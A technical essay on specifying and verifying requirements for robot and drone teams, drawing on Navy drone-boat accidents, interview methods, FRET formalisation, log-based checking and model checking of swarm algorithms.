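US Navy drone boats are much closer to a robot team, because the Navy wants them to move in swarms. Several Navy tests of the boats off California went wrong in 2025.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Emergency responders rescued the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a preliminary Navy finding that the drone boat had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer a follow-up question about whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. It halted the activity for a safety stand-down and said it was introducing more safety procedures, but its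 statement did not describe them.

In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes this as apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels.

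Jeans, who revealed the collision for Reuters that August, cites an anonymous source with direct knowledge of both incidents. The source blamed human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Pausing a contract may prevent one supplier's software from causing another accident, but it sets no requirements for the next supplier's software.

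Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post highly critical of the defence company Anduril, describes a May 2025 test in which the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats. Boats running Anduril's software rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews were towing them back until 9 a.m. the next day. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. A stopped boat drifts, and other boats may be heading towards it at full speed, so "stop if anything goes wrong", often a good rule for a robot in a corridor, may not be safe for a boat. Designers therefore need to consider what a boat does when it detects a fault. One obvious requirement would be for every moving boat to avoid a stopped teammate, even one that no longer reports its position.

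*Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that in August 2025 a worldwide failure of the Starlink satellite network cut off two dozen Navy drone boats for almost an hour. A Navy safety report on tests that April had already noted that Starlink struggled with the data from several vehicles at once. It also listed problems with a radio supplier and another network provider, so adding a backup link might not have been enough. The boats also needed a specified safe behavior for when they had no link at all, even if Starlink's benefits justified the risk of an outage, as one outside analyst argued.

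The other case involved a single civilian drone boat on Lake Erie in August 2024 and led to much more specific public recommendations. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) describes the findings that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published in October 2026. A motor yacht ran over a 16-foot research boat that was collecting water samples. The yacht's driver had folded down the radar mast, wasn't monitoring the radio and never saw the boat. But the research boat rose only about a foot above the water, and its remote pilot was passively monitoring it while it kept itself within 150 feet of a set position.

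The NTSB found this monitoring insufficient for an area with many pleasure boats. It recommended that NOAA, the US ocean agency that operated the boat, match its monitoring to each drone boat's actual autonomy, operating mode and location, and test whether other boaters can detect its drone boats. It also recommended that the Coast Guard set national safety standards and then make them regulations. It is too early to know whether the agencies will comply, but the Coast Guard has been slow to issue guidance on uncrewed vessels. It drafted guidance in September 2020 and still had not published it when the NTSB's report came out.

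### What accident records leave out

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because estimating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the hours of operation. Anduril told Reuters that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours and that the failures Reuters had documented were isolated examples from hundreds of tests, but Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. Four failures in 2,000 hours would be one every 500 hours, while 100 would be one every 20 hours, no better than the best figure in Carlson's thesis.

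Accident records also omit successes. In June 2026 a Saronic drone boat rescued the crew of a helicopter that had gone down at sea (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The following month, US forces used three of the company's Corsair boats to attack a naval maintenance facility (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). BlackSea's boats took part in their first live-fire exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). Someone who knew only about the 2025 accidents might have advised against sending a drone boat to the helicopter crew, but the later missions don't prove that anyone has fixed the faults behind the collision.

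Secrecy makes both kinds of evidence harder to use. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could exploit a detailed description of how a drone boat loses contact. But the Navy can explain accidents without revealing everything. The U.S. Department of War has published findings about the crewed aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which lost a fighter jet from its hangar bay in April 2025 while manoeuvring to avoid a ballistic missile. Investigators named a brake failure as the main cause and poor communication between control rooms as a contributing one. Other developers could learn which interface failed on the drone boats if the Navy published a similar level of detail about them. Public databases only partly fill the gap. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026), the entry for the capsized support boat, dates from a year after the accident and relies on others' reports.

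Investigators know in hindsight which icon on the Patriot screen was wrong, so they can easily see which warnings mattered, but the crew had to decide before they knew the outcome. A requirement to "investigate every unusual track" might have saved the two aircraft, but a crew that followed it during a missile attack could miss a real missile. Anyone proposing a new rule should therefore test it on successful missions too, and count the unnecessary stops or delays it would have caused.

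Rules can also focus too narrowly on the last failure. The 12 years of training on ballistic missiles began around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at coalition forces. It may have been a response to that war, and it left crews less prepared for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Training them only on friendly aircraft would repeat the mistake by leaving them less prepared for missiles.

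### Failures nobody had specified

Despite these limits, accidents can expose hazards that no one thought to include in a requirement. Engineers testing a drone boat's autonomy would check how it follows a route or avoids a ship. They might never consider the engine starting while the boat is under tow, because the boat isn't on a mission then. Interviews would probably miss this hazard too.

Real use also combines parts that engineers have tested separately. If the anonymous account of the drone-boat incidents is right, the problem was partly in how the boats' own systems worked with another supplier's software. Each could have passed its own tests. The July collision also depended on one boat having stopped while another kept going.

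Engineers can learn more from an accident by looking for the general hazard behind it. The requirement "A drone boat must not start its engine while a support boat is towing it" would prevent a repeat of the June accident and little else. A broader requirement would be "No robot may move under its own power while a person is handling it or is within its danger area, unless that person has released it." This also covers changing a drone's battery and the accidental launch of a real drone near the safety crew, which the OFFSET commander feared. Rescue robots would need an exception, because a trapped person can't press a release button and the robot may have to move to help.

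## Turning experience into requirements that can be tested

A rule against robots moving under their own power near people covers many accidents, but it can't be tested until it specifies how far the danger area extends and what counts as releasing the robot. Most lessons from interviews, trials and accidents start out this vague. To make one testable, engineers identify the hazard behind it, state when the requirement applies and what must happen then, and set a limit such as a time or a distance. They may also translate the requirement into a formal language that software can check. Because these steps can change its meaning, they then take the requirement back to the people who raised the problem.

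### Asking about specific incidents

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has published a method for the first steps. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) recommends 90-minute interviews with at least three to five experienced people in each role. The interviewer describes the planned system so that people can imagine using it, then asks about real events. For example, the interviewer asks about predictability by finding out what people most need to know about what might happen next, and whether "next" means minutes, hours or days. To ask about observability, the interviewer has them describe a time when the system's behaviour confused them.

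Specific incidents are much more useful to engineers than general requests. A drone pilot who asks for "better awareness" gives an engineer little idea of what to change. If the pilot describes sending a second drone to a roof because the screen still showed the first one's old destination, the engineer knows what went wrong and which display to fix.

The interviewers then sort the answers into themes, including observability, predictability and calibrated trust. They have to keep each answer's context. In one example from the guide, an expert says "Yes, it takes into account the terrain", which means little without the question about how the software calculates travel times.

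Engineers can then start from the guide's general requirements and use the interviews to make them specific. For example, the general requirement that the operator can redirect the automation's tasks became two requirements for an autonomous telescope. The operator must be able to change the scan pattern, and must be able to redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome. Alternatively, engineers can group similar interview answers and write new requirements from them.

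The general observability requirements cover what the automation is doing, how reliable it is in particular conditions, why it made an error and how its activities may change. The predictability requirements include communicating the automation's goals, abilities and limits. McDermott and colleagues kept these requirements broad so that they would apply to many systems, and warn that some may contradict each other. One requirement lists seven kinds of information, from goals to difficulties. Showing all seven for five robots would put 35 items on the screen, which would conflict with the operators' demand for a light workload.

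Another predictability requirement is that the automation match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances". No test could cover all circumstances, and a well-behaved robot could fail the requirement because its operator had mistaken expectations.

The guide also has questions for evaluating a finished design. In a 2017 trial with a prototype for controlling uncrewed vehicles, the evaluators found that automatically started tactics appeared on the screen without explanation, and the operator had to find out why. Vehicles with failed sensors also carried on until the operator noticed the failure. Each finding could become a retrospective requirement, such as showing what triggered a tactic.

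### From a complaint to a formula

Suppose an operator complains, "I need to know where it is going." When asked for an incident, the operator says that a robot left for another room while the screen still showed the first room as its destination. The operator told a crew that a robot was about to search the first room, and nobody searched it. The hazard is that people act on an out-of-date destination.

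Engineers can look for related hazards by applying a list of guide words. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, and the hazard analysis they started from used five such words. Applied to the destination display, they give:

| Guide word | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Omission | The new destination never appears |
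| Commission | A new destination appears although the robot has not changed task |
| Early | A destination appears before the robot has settled on it |
| Late | The new destination appears after the operator has acted on the old one |
| Value | The wrong room appears |

A first requirement might be "Whenever a robot changes task, the screen shows its new destination within 2 seconds." This covers omission and lateness. The other failures need at least one more requirement, such as "The destination on the screen always matches the robot's current task, except during the 2 seconds after a change."

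The two-second limit needs a reason. In the dressing study, the researchers changed a requirement for corrective action in a "timely manner" to one for action within 30 seconds, based on an expert's experience of laboratory experiments. For the display, engineers could measure how quickly operators act on what they see. If operators take at least three seconds to read the map and give an order, a two-second limit leaves a second to spare. A fast drone might need a tighter limit, because at 15 metres per second it covers 30 metres in two seconds.

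The next step is to formalise the requirement. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) has its own structured English, with separate fields for the condition, the component responsible, the timing and the response. Engineers can also add an operating mode or a probability. In this language, the requirement might read:

`Upon task_change System shall within 2 seconds satisfy new_destination_shown`

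FRET turns sentences like this into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In a simplified form, the result is:

G(change → F≤2 shown)

G means "always", the arrow means "if ... then", and F≤2 means "at some point within the next two seconds". The formula therefore means that whenever a robot changes task, its new destination appears within two seconds.

Filling in the fields forces engineers to make decisions that they could leave open in ordinary English, such as who is responsible. If the component were "Robot" instead of "System", a supplier could argue that the robot had sent its message on time and the network caused the delay. The engineers could divide the two seconds, allowing half a second for the robot, one second for the network and half a second for the display.

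Requirement writers also decide whether a condition counts only when it becomes true or for as long as it stays true. FRET uses words such as "upon" for the first case and "whenever" for the second. "Upon low battery, alert the operator within 2 seconds" requires one alert. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" would require an alert at least every two seconds until the robot had recharged.

Engineers must also define the terms in the formula. If "shown" means only that some destination is on the screen, the old destination would satisfy the formula at the moment of the change, so "shown" has to refer to the destination for that particular change. They must also decide what should happen if a robot changes task twice within a second, since showing the first destination may then only confuse the operator.

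### Looking for conflicts

FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy a whole set of requirements. On a covert military mission, for example, the robots might have to obey "A robot must not transmit during radio silence." If a blocked route forces a robot to change task during the silence, the system can't satisfy both rules. But FRET can find this conflict only if the engineers have also specified that the display can't show a new destination until the robot transmits it.

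A missing assumption can also make a reasonable requirement look impossible. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to build a controller from this requirement would report that it can't, because nobody has ruled out walls that move and hit the robot. People reading the requirement would assume without noticing that walls don't move.

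The dressing study shows how much this work depends on people who know the task. It took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing robot, who checked whether each formal requirement matched the intended behaviour. A FRET expert checked the formalisation. A rescue service would need a similar pair of experts, with an experienced operator in place of the robot expert.

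### Checking the requirement against a log

A mission log can show whether the team met the requirement. If the log contains 200 task changes and the display showed 190 of the new destinations within two seconds, the system broke the requirement ten times. The formula is false for this log, as it would be after a single late display, but the count also gives the compliance rate of 95%.

The operator may hardly notice the ten failures if they are spread over ten missions. If they all happened in the same two minutes, the operator was working from a badly outdated map, perhaps at the worst possible time. Engineers should therefore check when and where the failures happened before they accept a requirement such as "95% of changes shown in time", which this log would just meet.

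The log must also record the right events, with accurate times. If the robot's clock is one second behind the display's, a delay of 1.5 seconds will appear as 2.5 seconds. A log kept at the command post may omit task changes by robots that have lost contact, although those are the changes the operator is least likely to know about. The silent robots in the apartment block could have changed task five times without such a log showing any failures.

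### Why full compliance is not enough

The display shows each new destination only after the robot has chosen it. Even if engineers fix the display and the next log shows that all 200 destinations appeared on it in time, this wouldn't prove that the operator can predict what the team will do.

The operator may also miss the information. If 100 robots each change task every five minutes, a new destination appears every three seconds on average. An operator who spends half a minute checking a possible survivor would miss about ten of them, even though the system complied with the requirement.

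An operator who reads every destination may still not know the rule used to choose it, as with the two robots that divided up two rooms by total driving distance.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of awareness: perceiving the system's state, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The destination rule supports the first level. The paper reports that its own categories of requirement do not fully cover the third, which includes foreseeing when responsibility will pass between person and robot.

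To test predictability, evaluators would freeze the screen and ask operators where a robot will go next, as Ahlskog and colleagues did with a simulated drone swarm. Suppose operators answer 90 of 150 such questions correctly, a score of 60%, even though the display complied every time. With four possible rooms, guessing would score about 25%, so the display and their training have helped, but perhaps not enough to send a crew into a building. Users and engineers could then agree on a minimum score as a separate requirement.

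Another gap in the formula is that a team whose robots never change task satisfies it, because the condition never occurs. A developer could improve compliance by making the robots help one another less often. To prevent this, the team also needs a requirement to reassign tasks when a robot fails or finds its route blocked.

Engineers should then show the result to the operator who complained. The operator may care only about robots that are leaving an unfinished room, rather than every robot's destination. That would give a narrower requirement and a less cluttered display.

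### Learning requirements from logs

Software can also generate candidate requirements from logs. An engineer might give it the template "After a task change, the new destination appears within *T* seconds" and have it find the smallest *T* that holds for every recorded change. If the slowest display took nine seconds, the limit would be nine seconds. Every recorded change would then meet the requirement, but only because the limit was calculated from those same records.

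This method finds what usually happens, which may be very different from what should happen. It can still help spot changes. If destinations have always appeared within nine seconds and one now takes 40, someone should investigate. But the safe limit has to be based on the hazard, and here the operators needed two seconds.

Labelled logs provide more information. Operators could mark the moments when a robot surprised them, and software could look for conditions that were common in those moments and rare otherwise. It might find that most surprises came when a robot left a room before finishing its search. The operators could then say whether leaving early was the problem or only coincided with something else, such as a poor connection.

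A learned rule also applies only to conditions like those in the logs. If the logs come from dry car parks, a learned limit on how long a healthy robot stops may be wrong in a smoke-filled basement.

Even if 200 independent task changes all meet a limit chosen beforehand, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a team making 1,000 changes a day would average about 15 failures a day.

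### Requirements from past space missions

Engineers can base some formal requirements on existing templates, called patterns, instead of writing them from scratch. One pattern for robots is "if this happens, respond immediately". Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, collected 116 requirements from 14 publications, most of them about space missions and a few about aircraft. They translated the requirements into FRET's structured English and compared them with existing patterns for robots.

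Of the 116 requirements, 41 fitted a known pattern and 52 were variations on one, so known patterns covered about 80% with some adjustment. Another 18 fell under five new patterns:

| New pattern | What it requires | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | Each phase of a mission leads to the next | 11 |
| Transmit | With the necessary connections, send data until all of it has gone | 3 |
| Reconnect | After losing a connection, keep trying to restore it | 1 |
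| Stay in perimeter | Remain inside a given area while doing something | 2 |
| Keep-out zone | Stay out of a given area while doing something | 1 |

One of the remaining five was a variation on the transmit pattern, and the other four needed further study.

Several of these patterns would be useful to a rescue team, but they leave out important details. The reconnect pattern doesn't require the robot to succeed in reconnecting, because a connection may be impossible. A robot behind a concrete wall could satisfy the pattern by standing still and calling the base until its battery ran out. Experts interviewed for the catalogue said that a robot should try for a limited time and then do something else, like the apartment-block rule that sends a robot back after five minutes.

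The patterns also suit single robots better than teams. Several experts pointed out that FRET has no direct way to refer to "all robots" or "every pair of robots". Engineers can copy the destination rule five times for a team of five, but a requirement that every pair of robots in a swarm of 100 stay in contact would need 4,950 copies.

Recovering requirements from old documents also involves guesswork. The original sentences often gave no timing, so Etumi and colleagues mostly inferred it from what they knew of the mission. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a formal requirement can follow the rules of its language and still be wrong, and the catalogue seems to contain two examples. An aircraft requirement that "at least one" side be the pilot flying side became a formula that appears to mean "at most one", which would allow none. A Mars rover was supposed to deploy its parachute after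 reaching a safe speed, but the formal version compares distances and leaves out speed.

### Checking for missing requirements

Almost all the experts in the space study noticed that the patterns did not cover error handling or recovery from failures. Mavridou and colleagues found a similar gap when they sorted 448 requirements for human-robot teamwork, of which 61 came from emergency response and 58 from defence.

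| Type of requirement | Emergency response (61) | Defence (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the system's status | 7 | 8 |
| Explaining decisions | 0 | 4 |
| Coordinating several people or robots | 3 | 0 |
| Entering or keeping a safe state | 7 | 3 |
| Override and shutdown | 0 | 1 |
| Recovering from a failure | 0 | 0 |

Several demands from the interview studies are rare or missing here, such as a reason for each change of plan and a known response when one drone fails. The requirements for safe states partly cover the response to a drone failure, but not how the team should recover.

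The counts come from only four emergency sources and two defence sources, so they don't show what rescue services or armies require in general. A larger collection might well include many shutdown requirements. The categories are still useful as a checklist. An engineer who sorts draft requirements into them and finds none under "failure recovery" can ask the operators about it before a robot fails in the field.

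### Building in social and legal norms

Some requirements come more from society than from operators. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that designers of emergency robots should consider social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural norms during design rather than adding them afterwards.

Setting privacy requirements early can matter. A search robot, for example, will film injured people in their homes. If its designers decide from the start that only rescuers and medical staff may see these images, they can build the network and storage around that decision. If they decide this when the robot already sends video to every tablet at the scene, they may have to redesign much of the system, and they can't take back images that people have already copied.

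The norm still has to become something a tester can check. "Respect casualties' privacy" could become "Images of a casualty go only to the rescue and medical teams, unless the incident commander approves wider sharing." A tester could place a mannequin in front of the camera and see which devices receive the picture. But this works only if the robot recognises the casualty, and it may not detect a person covered in dust. Restricting all video by default would avoid that problem, but it would also withhold harmless pictures that could help other crews.

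Many norms are harder to turn into testable requirements because people rely on judgement to apply them. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a British traffic rule that drivers should move back to the left promptly after overtaking, without cutting in. The rule gives no distance, and learner drivers spend much of their training on such cases. Emergencies also create exceptions. A robot that should normally stay out of a private bedroom may have to search it after an earthquake.

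The call for early norms dates from 2022, but when Mavridou and colleagues published their collection in 2026, they had found no case studies with ethical requirements. They were looking for requirements about teamwork, so such case studies may exist elsewhere, but including ethical requirements was evidently not yet routine in the work they examined.

### Before or after observing the team

The opposing view is that engineers can specify some emergent behaviour only after they have observed it. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) counts a pattern as emergent behaviour only if an observer considers it interesting by some chosen measure. Engineers can't write a requirement that names a pattern they haven't imagined.

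*Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2023) comes close to this approach. It describes a way to search for the whole range of behaviours that robots with given abilities could produce, rather than designing a swarm for one task. A fire service could use a similar search in simulation. If it found that its robots sometimes gather in a doorway, it could write a requirement to prevent this.

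In the doorway example, waiting for the first real blockage before setting a requirement could lead to a firefighter's death. Without knowing what the swarm would do, engineers could have required the robots to keep a one-metre path clear through every exit. That rule would cover robots that gather, circle or break down in a doorway. An early requirement can limit a harmful outcome even if nobody can describe the behaviour that might cause it.

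Early requirements cover only the outcomes someone thinks of. People writing requirements might remember to keep exits clear but not consider that air from the rotors of 20 drones could fan a fire. Observation can reveal such a hazard if someone looks beyond the swarm's success at its task. An observer who measured only the area searched could rate a swarm highly even if it blocked a doorway.

The two views are closer than they first appear. Abeywickrama and colleagues themselves doubt that fixing all the requirements before design will work for swarms, and want certification to continue while robots are in use. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) likewise sets limits based on hazards before designing a swarm's behaviour, then revises the work as testing reveals problems. This seems the best approach for rescue and military teams too. Limits on harm, and norms that affect the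 basic design, should come early, while rules about particular patterns of behaviour can follow once engineers have seen those patterns.

When engineers write requirements late, they may write them to match what the system already does. Suppose the swarm blocks a doorway in each of 50 trials, for at most 40 seconds. The developers then propose a limit of 45 seconds, and the swarm passes every trial. But if firefighters need the doorway clear within ten seconds, and the swarm took longer in 12 trials, it failed 24% of them.

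In a milder case from the space catalogue, a source explained that small robots on the International Space Station found their position using fixed beacons, which limited them to a two-metre cube. The catalogue made staying inside the cube a requirement. That may be a sensible operating limit, because the robots can't find their position outside the cube. But meeting the requirement wouldn't show that the cube was large enough for the astronauts' work, or that the robots were safe around people inside it.

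Developers can reduce this risk by recording the reason for each limit and testing it on missions they didn't use to write it. For the doorway, the firefighters should choose the limit before they see the swarm's results. If a later drill shows that crews can safely wait 20 seconds, the service can relax the limit and record the drill as the reason. It shouldn't relax the limit just because the robots need 20 seconds.

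## Mathematical proof and model checking of robot teams

A mathematical proof can show that a model of a swarm never blocks a doorway for more than ten seconds, whereas fifty trials can only show how often the swarm does. The most common method of proof is model checking, in which a program examines every state the model can reach to check whether a stated property holds. Simulation only samples those states, so *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) recommends combining model checking with simulation and experiments.

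### Two robots and a corridor

Suppose robots A and B are at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one robot. Each follows the rule "enter if the other is not inside". A simple model gives each robot three modes: waiting, inside and through. A state of the team is a combination of both robots' modes, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. A transition is a single step between states, such as A entering the corridor.

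The model checker starts with both robots waiting and lists every state the team could reach in one step. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no new states. It reaches eight of the nine states but never the one with both robots inside the corridor, which proves that they cannot meet there.

Real robots could still meet there, because a robot checks the corridor and then takes a moment to enter. Adding a fourth mode, "checked and about to enter", gives 16 states, and now the search finds a collision in four steps:

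1. A checks the corridor and finds it empty.
2. B checks the corridor and finds it empty.
3. A enters.
4. B enters.

A sequence like this is called a counterexample, and it shows engineers what to fix. The problem did not appear in the smaller model because that model represented checking and entering as one step.

Engineers could make each robot reserve the corridor before entering. This would guarantee a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. In temporal logic, this property is G not (A inside and B inside), where G means "always". But if the robot with the reservation breaks down, the other one waits forever, and even two robots that never moved would satisfy the safety property. The team therefore also needs a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. In this case it is F (A through and B through), where F means "at some point".

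### Why the number of states explodes

If one robot has *k* possible states, a team of *n* robots has up to *kⁿ*. The four-mode corridor model has 16 states for two robots, 1,024 for five and about 1.1 trillion for 20.

Adding the robots' positions greatly increases the number of combinations to check. A robot on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, facing one of eight directions, has 20,000 possible combinations of position and heading. Five such robots have 3.2 × 10²¹ combinations, which would take about 100,000 years to check at a billion per second.

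Most of these combinations may be unreachable, and software can treat some of the others as equivalent. If the robots are identical, for example, it doesn't matter which of them is in which place. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) applies this idea to swarm navigation. For five robots, though, it can reduce the number of states by a factor of at most 120, because there are 120 ways to order them.

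Engineers can also leave out detail, but then the model may miss a fault, as the three-mode corridor model did. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* describes research that modelled the robots' control software very closely. Model checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots, even though the models left out the physics of how robots move.

### A swarm that should stay together

Several of the main studies examine a simple swarm rule, the alpha algorithm, which keeps robots within radio range of one another. Each robot drives forward and regularly broadcasts a short message. If it receives messages from too few neighbours, it turns around. Once it receives messages from enough of them again, it turns left or right at random, which stops the swarm from bunching up. Not needing to know their positions would help the robots in a collapsed building without GPS.

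Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2005), showed how to write both the robots' rules and the swarm's desired behaviour in temporal logic. They specified two emergent properties:

- However long the swarm has been running, there will be a later moment when every robot is in contact with at least one other.
- From some moment on, every robot is always in contact with at least *k* others.

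Neither property would be enough for a rescue team. The first sets no time limit, so a robot could lose contact for an hour at a time and still satisfy it. The second allows the swarm to split into separate groups of *k* + 1 robots, as Winfield and colleagues point out.

To keep the logic manageable, they put the robots on a grid, allowed only four directions and left out collision avoidance. They had begun using an automatic theorem prover on a version with a fixed number of robots and a finite grid. They reported that such proofs were possible but slow, and the paper contains no proof of either property.

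Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) later used model checking on the alpha algorithm and found that it could fail with three robots. Suppose all three start in the same place, and two go east while the third goes west. The third robot loses contact, turns around and follows the others east. All three move at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two are still in contact with each other, so neither turns back.

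Two robots don't have this problem. If they lose each other, both turn around and meet again. An engineer who tested the rule on a pair of robots could easily conclude that it worked.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

For many questions about a large swarm, it doesn't matter which robot is doing what. A model can simply count how many robots are in each mode. With five modes, this greatly reduces the number of states:

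| Robots | States when tracking each robot | States when counting robots in each mode |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 126 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 10,626 |
| 100 | about 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 |

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) applies this method to robots that search for food, carry it to a nest and rest, or go home without any. It adds probabilities, such as a robot's chance of finding food, and uses a program called PRISM to calculate how likely the swarm is to satisfy a property. In one version, with 100 to 200 robots, the probability was 0.99 that at least ten robots would always be searching after the first 2,000 seconds. A similar result for a rescue swarm would be useful, but it wouldn't show that any particular robot would return.

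Another of their results is harder to use because it seems to combine very different conditions. They found a probability of 0.59 that the swarm's energy would stay at or above its starting level after 2,000 seconds, across swarms of 100 to 500 robots and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1. In their simulations, the swarm gained energy when the chance of finding food was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below. An operator would need the probability for their own swarm's size and chance of finding food.

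The model also rounds the number of robots changing mode to the nearest whole number. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 1% chance of finding food in the next time step, the expected number that find it is 0.2. The model rounds this to zero, so no robot in it ever finds food. Rounding may do little harm when estimating a large swarm's average energy, but it could hide the rare failures that matter most for safety. Konur and colleagues also left out collision avoidance.

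Some models are too large to check completely, even with counting. Statistical model checking instead generates random runs and uses them to estimate the probability that a property holds. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt) used both exhaustive and statistical checking on a swarm of flying robots searching for a target. Like ordinary simulation, statistical checking can miss rare failures, and 1,000 random runs would probably miss one that happens once in a million runs.

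### Proofs for teams of any size

A proof for 20 robots may no longer apply when one breaks down. Parameterised verification avoids this problem by proving a property for every team size, or for every size above some threshold.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a model that tracks one or a few robots individually. For the others, the model records only which states contain at least one robot, not how many, so it covers every larger team. If a property holds in the model, it holds for all these teams. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the model may allow behaviour that no actual team could produce.

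In that case, the software searches for a cutoff, a team size beyond which adding robots does not change whether a property holds. For the alpha algorithm on a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap around, the cutoff was three. A swarm of three robots could fail to stay connected, so any larger swarm could too. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes.

Checking team sizes one at a time could never have proved this. It also soon became impractical, as the model had 423 states for one robot and 177,243 for three, and the check for seven timed out. The published count for five robots, 2.76 × 10³⁴, looks too high. From one robot to three, each extra robot multiplied the count by about 20, and at that rate five robots would have roughly 74 million states.

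The proof shows that a team of any size from three robots up can fail, but not how likely failure is. If three robots choose their directions at random, the chance that two go one way and the third goes the opposite way is 19%. With 20 robots, the chance that 19 go one way and one goes the opposite way is less than one in ten billion. Other patterns may also cause failures, so the total risk could be much higher. A fire service would need a probabilistic model to decide whether to accept the risk.

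Kouvaros and Lomuscio's logic can also express what a robot "knows", meaning what is true in every situation that fits the robot's own data. A requirement for dividing up work might be that A leaves room 2 to B only if A knows that B will search it. The two robots that divided up rooms using different reports about a blocked corridor would fail this requirement.

Some behaviour appears only in a large enough swarm. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), call a property emergent if it holds in every swarm at or above a certain size. Their method calculates one swarm size for the model checker to check, and the result shows whether the property is emergent.

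They applied it to another rule for gathering robots, the Beta algorithm, again on a five-by-five grid. The property was that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. They calculated a size of 16 and concluded that the property fails for every swarm at least that large. Smaller swarms would need separate checks. They write that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots but leave building a tool for future work, so this result has less computational support than the one for the alpha algorithm.

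Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) proved in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* that no algorithm can always decide whether robots on a ring with any number of positions are safe if each robot moves at its own pace. An algorithm can decide this if the robots all move in step, but real robots rarely do. Sangnier and colleagues also found a class of robot programs for which safety can be decided even when the robots move at their own pace.

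In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano present a method that handles both probabilities and an unknown number of robots. It also works only in some cases, but it addresses the question an operator is most likely to ask, which is how probable success is when some robots may be missing.

### From a model to robot software

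Most of these swarm models treat robots as points that jump between squares. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) includes the robots' size, speed and laser scans. Timed Rebeca is a modelling language in which components react to messages and each action can take a set time. The paper also presents matching control software written in ROS2, a widely used framework for programming robots.

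The model has five robots, each 40 cm square, that must cross one another's paths on a 50-by-50 grid. A central map server plans their routes and tracks their positions. When something blocks its way, a robot stops, waits, and eventually backs off and requests a new route.

The grid squares are 25.5 cm wide, small enough that a collision between two squares is always detected. Trinh and colleagues also required that crossing a square take longer than two laser scans. With a scan every 100 milliseconds, this limits the speed to 0.255 / 0.2 = 1.275 metres per second. With a scan every 140 milliseconds, the limit is 0.91 metres per second.

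They checked six combinations of settings and ran the ROS2 software five times in simulation for each:

| Robot speeds (m/s) | Time between scans | States searched | Result of model checking | Simulations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 100 ms | 19,264 | Safe | 0 of 5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 100 ms | 20,554 | Safe | 0 of 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 100 ms | 15,747 | Safe | 0 of 5 |
| All 0.9 | 140 ms | 3,074 | Collision | 3 of 5 |
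| All 0.5 | 100 ms | 6,816 | Collision | 2 of 5 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 140 ms | 1,740 | Collision | 5 of 5 |

In one case, every robot moved at 0.5 metres per second, well below the speed limit, but they all waited the same time before backing off. Trinh and colleagues explain that the robots moved in lockstep and kept arriving at crossings together. An engineer who checked only the speed limit would have approved these settings.

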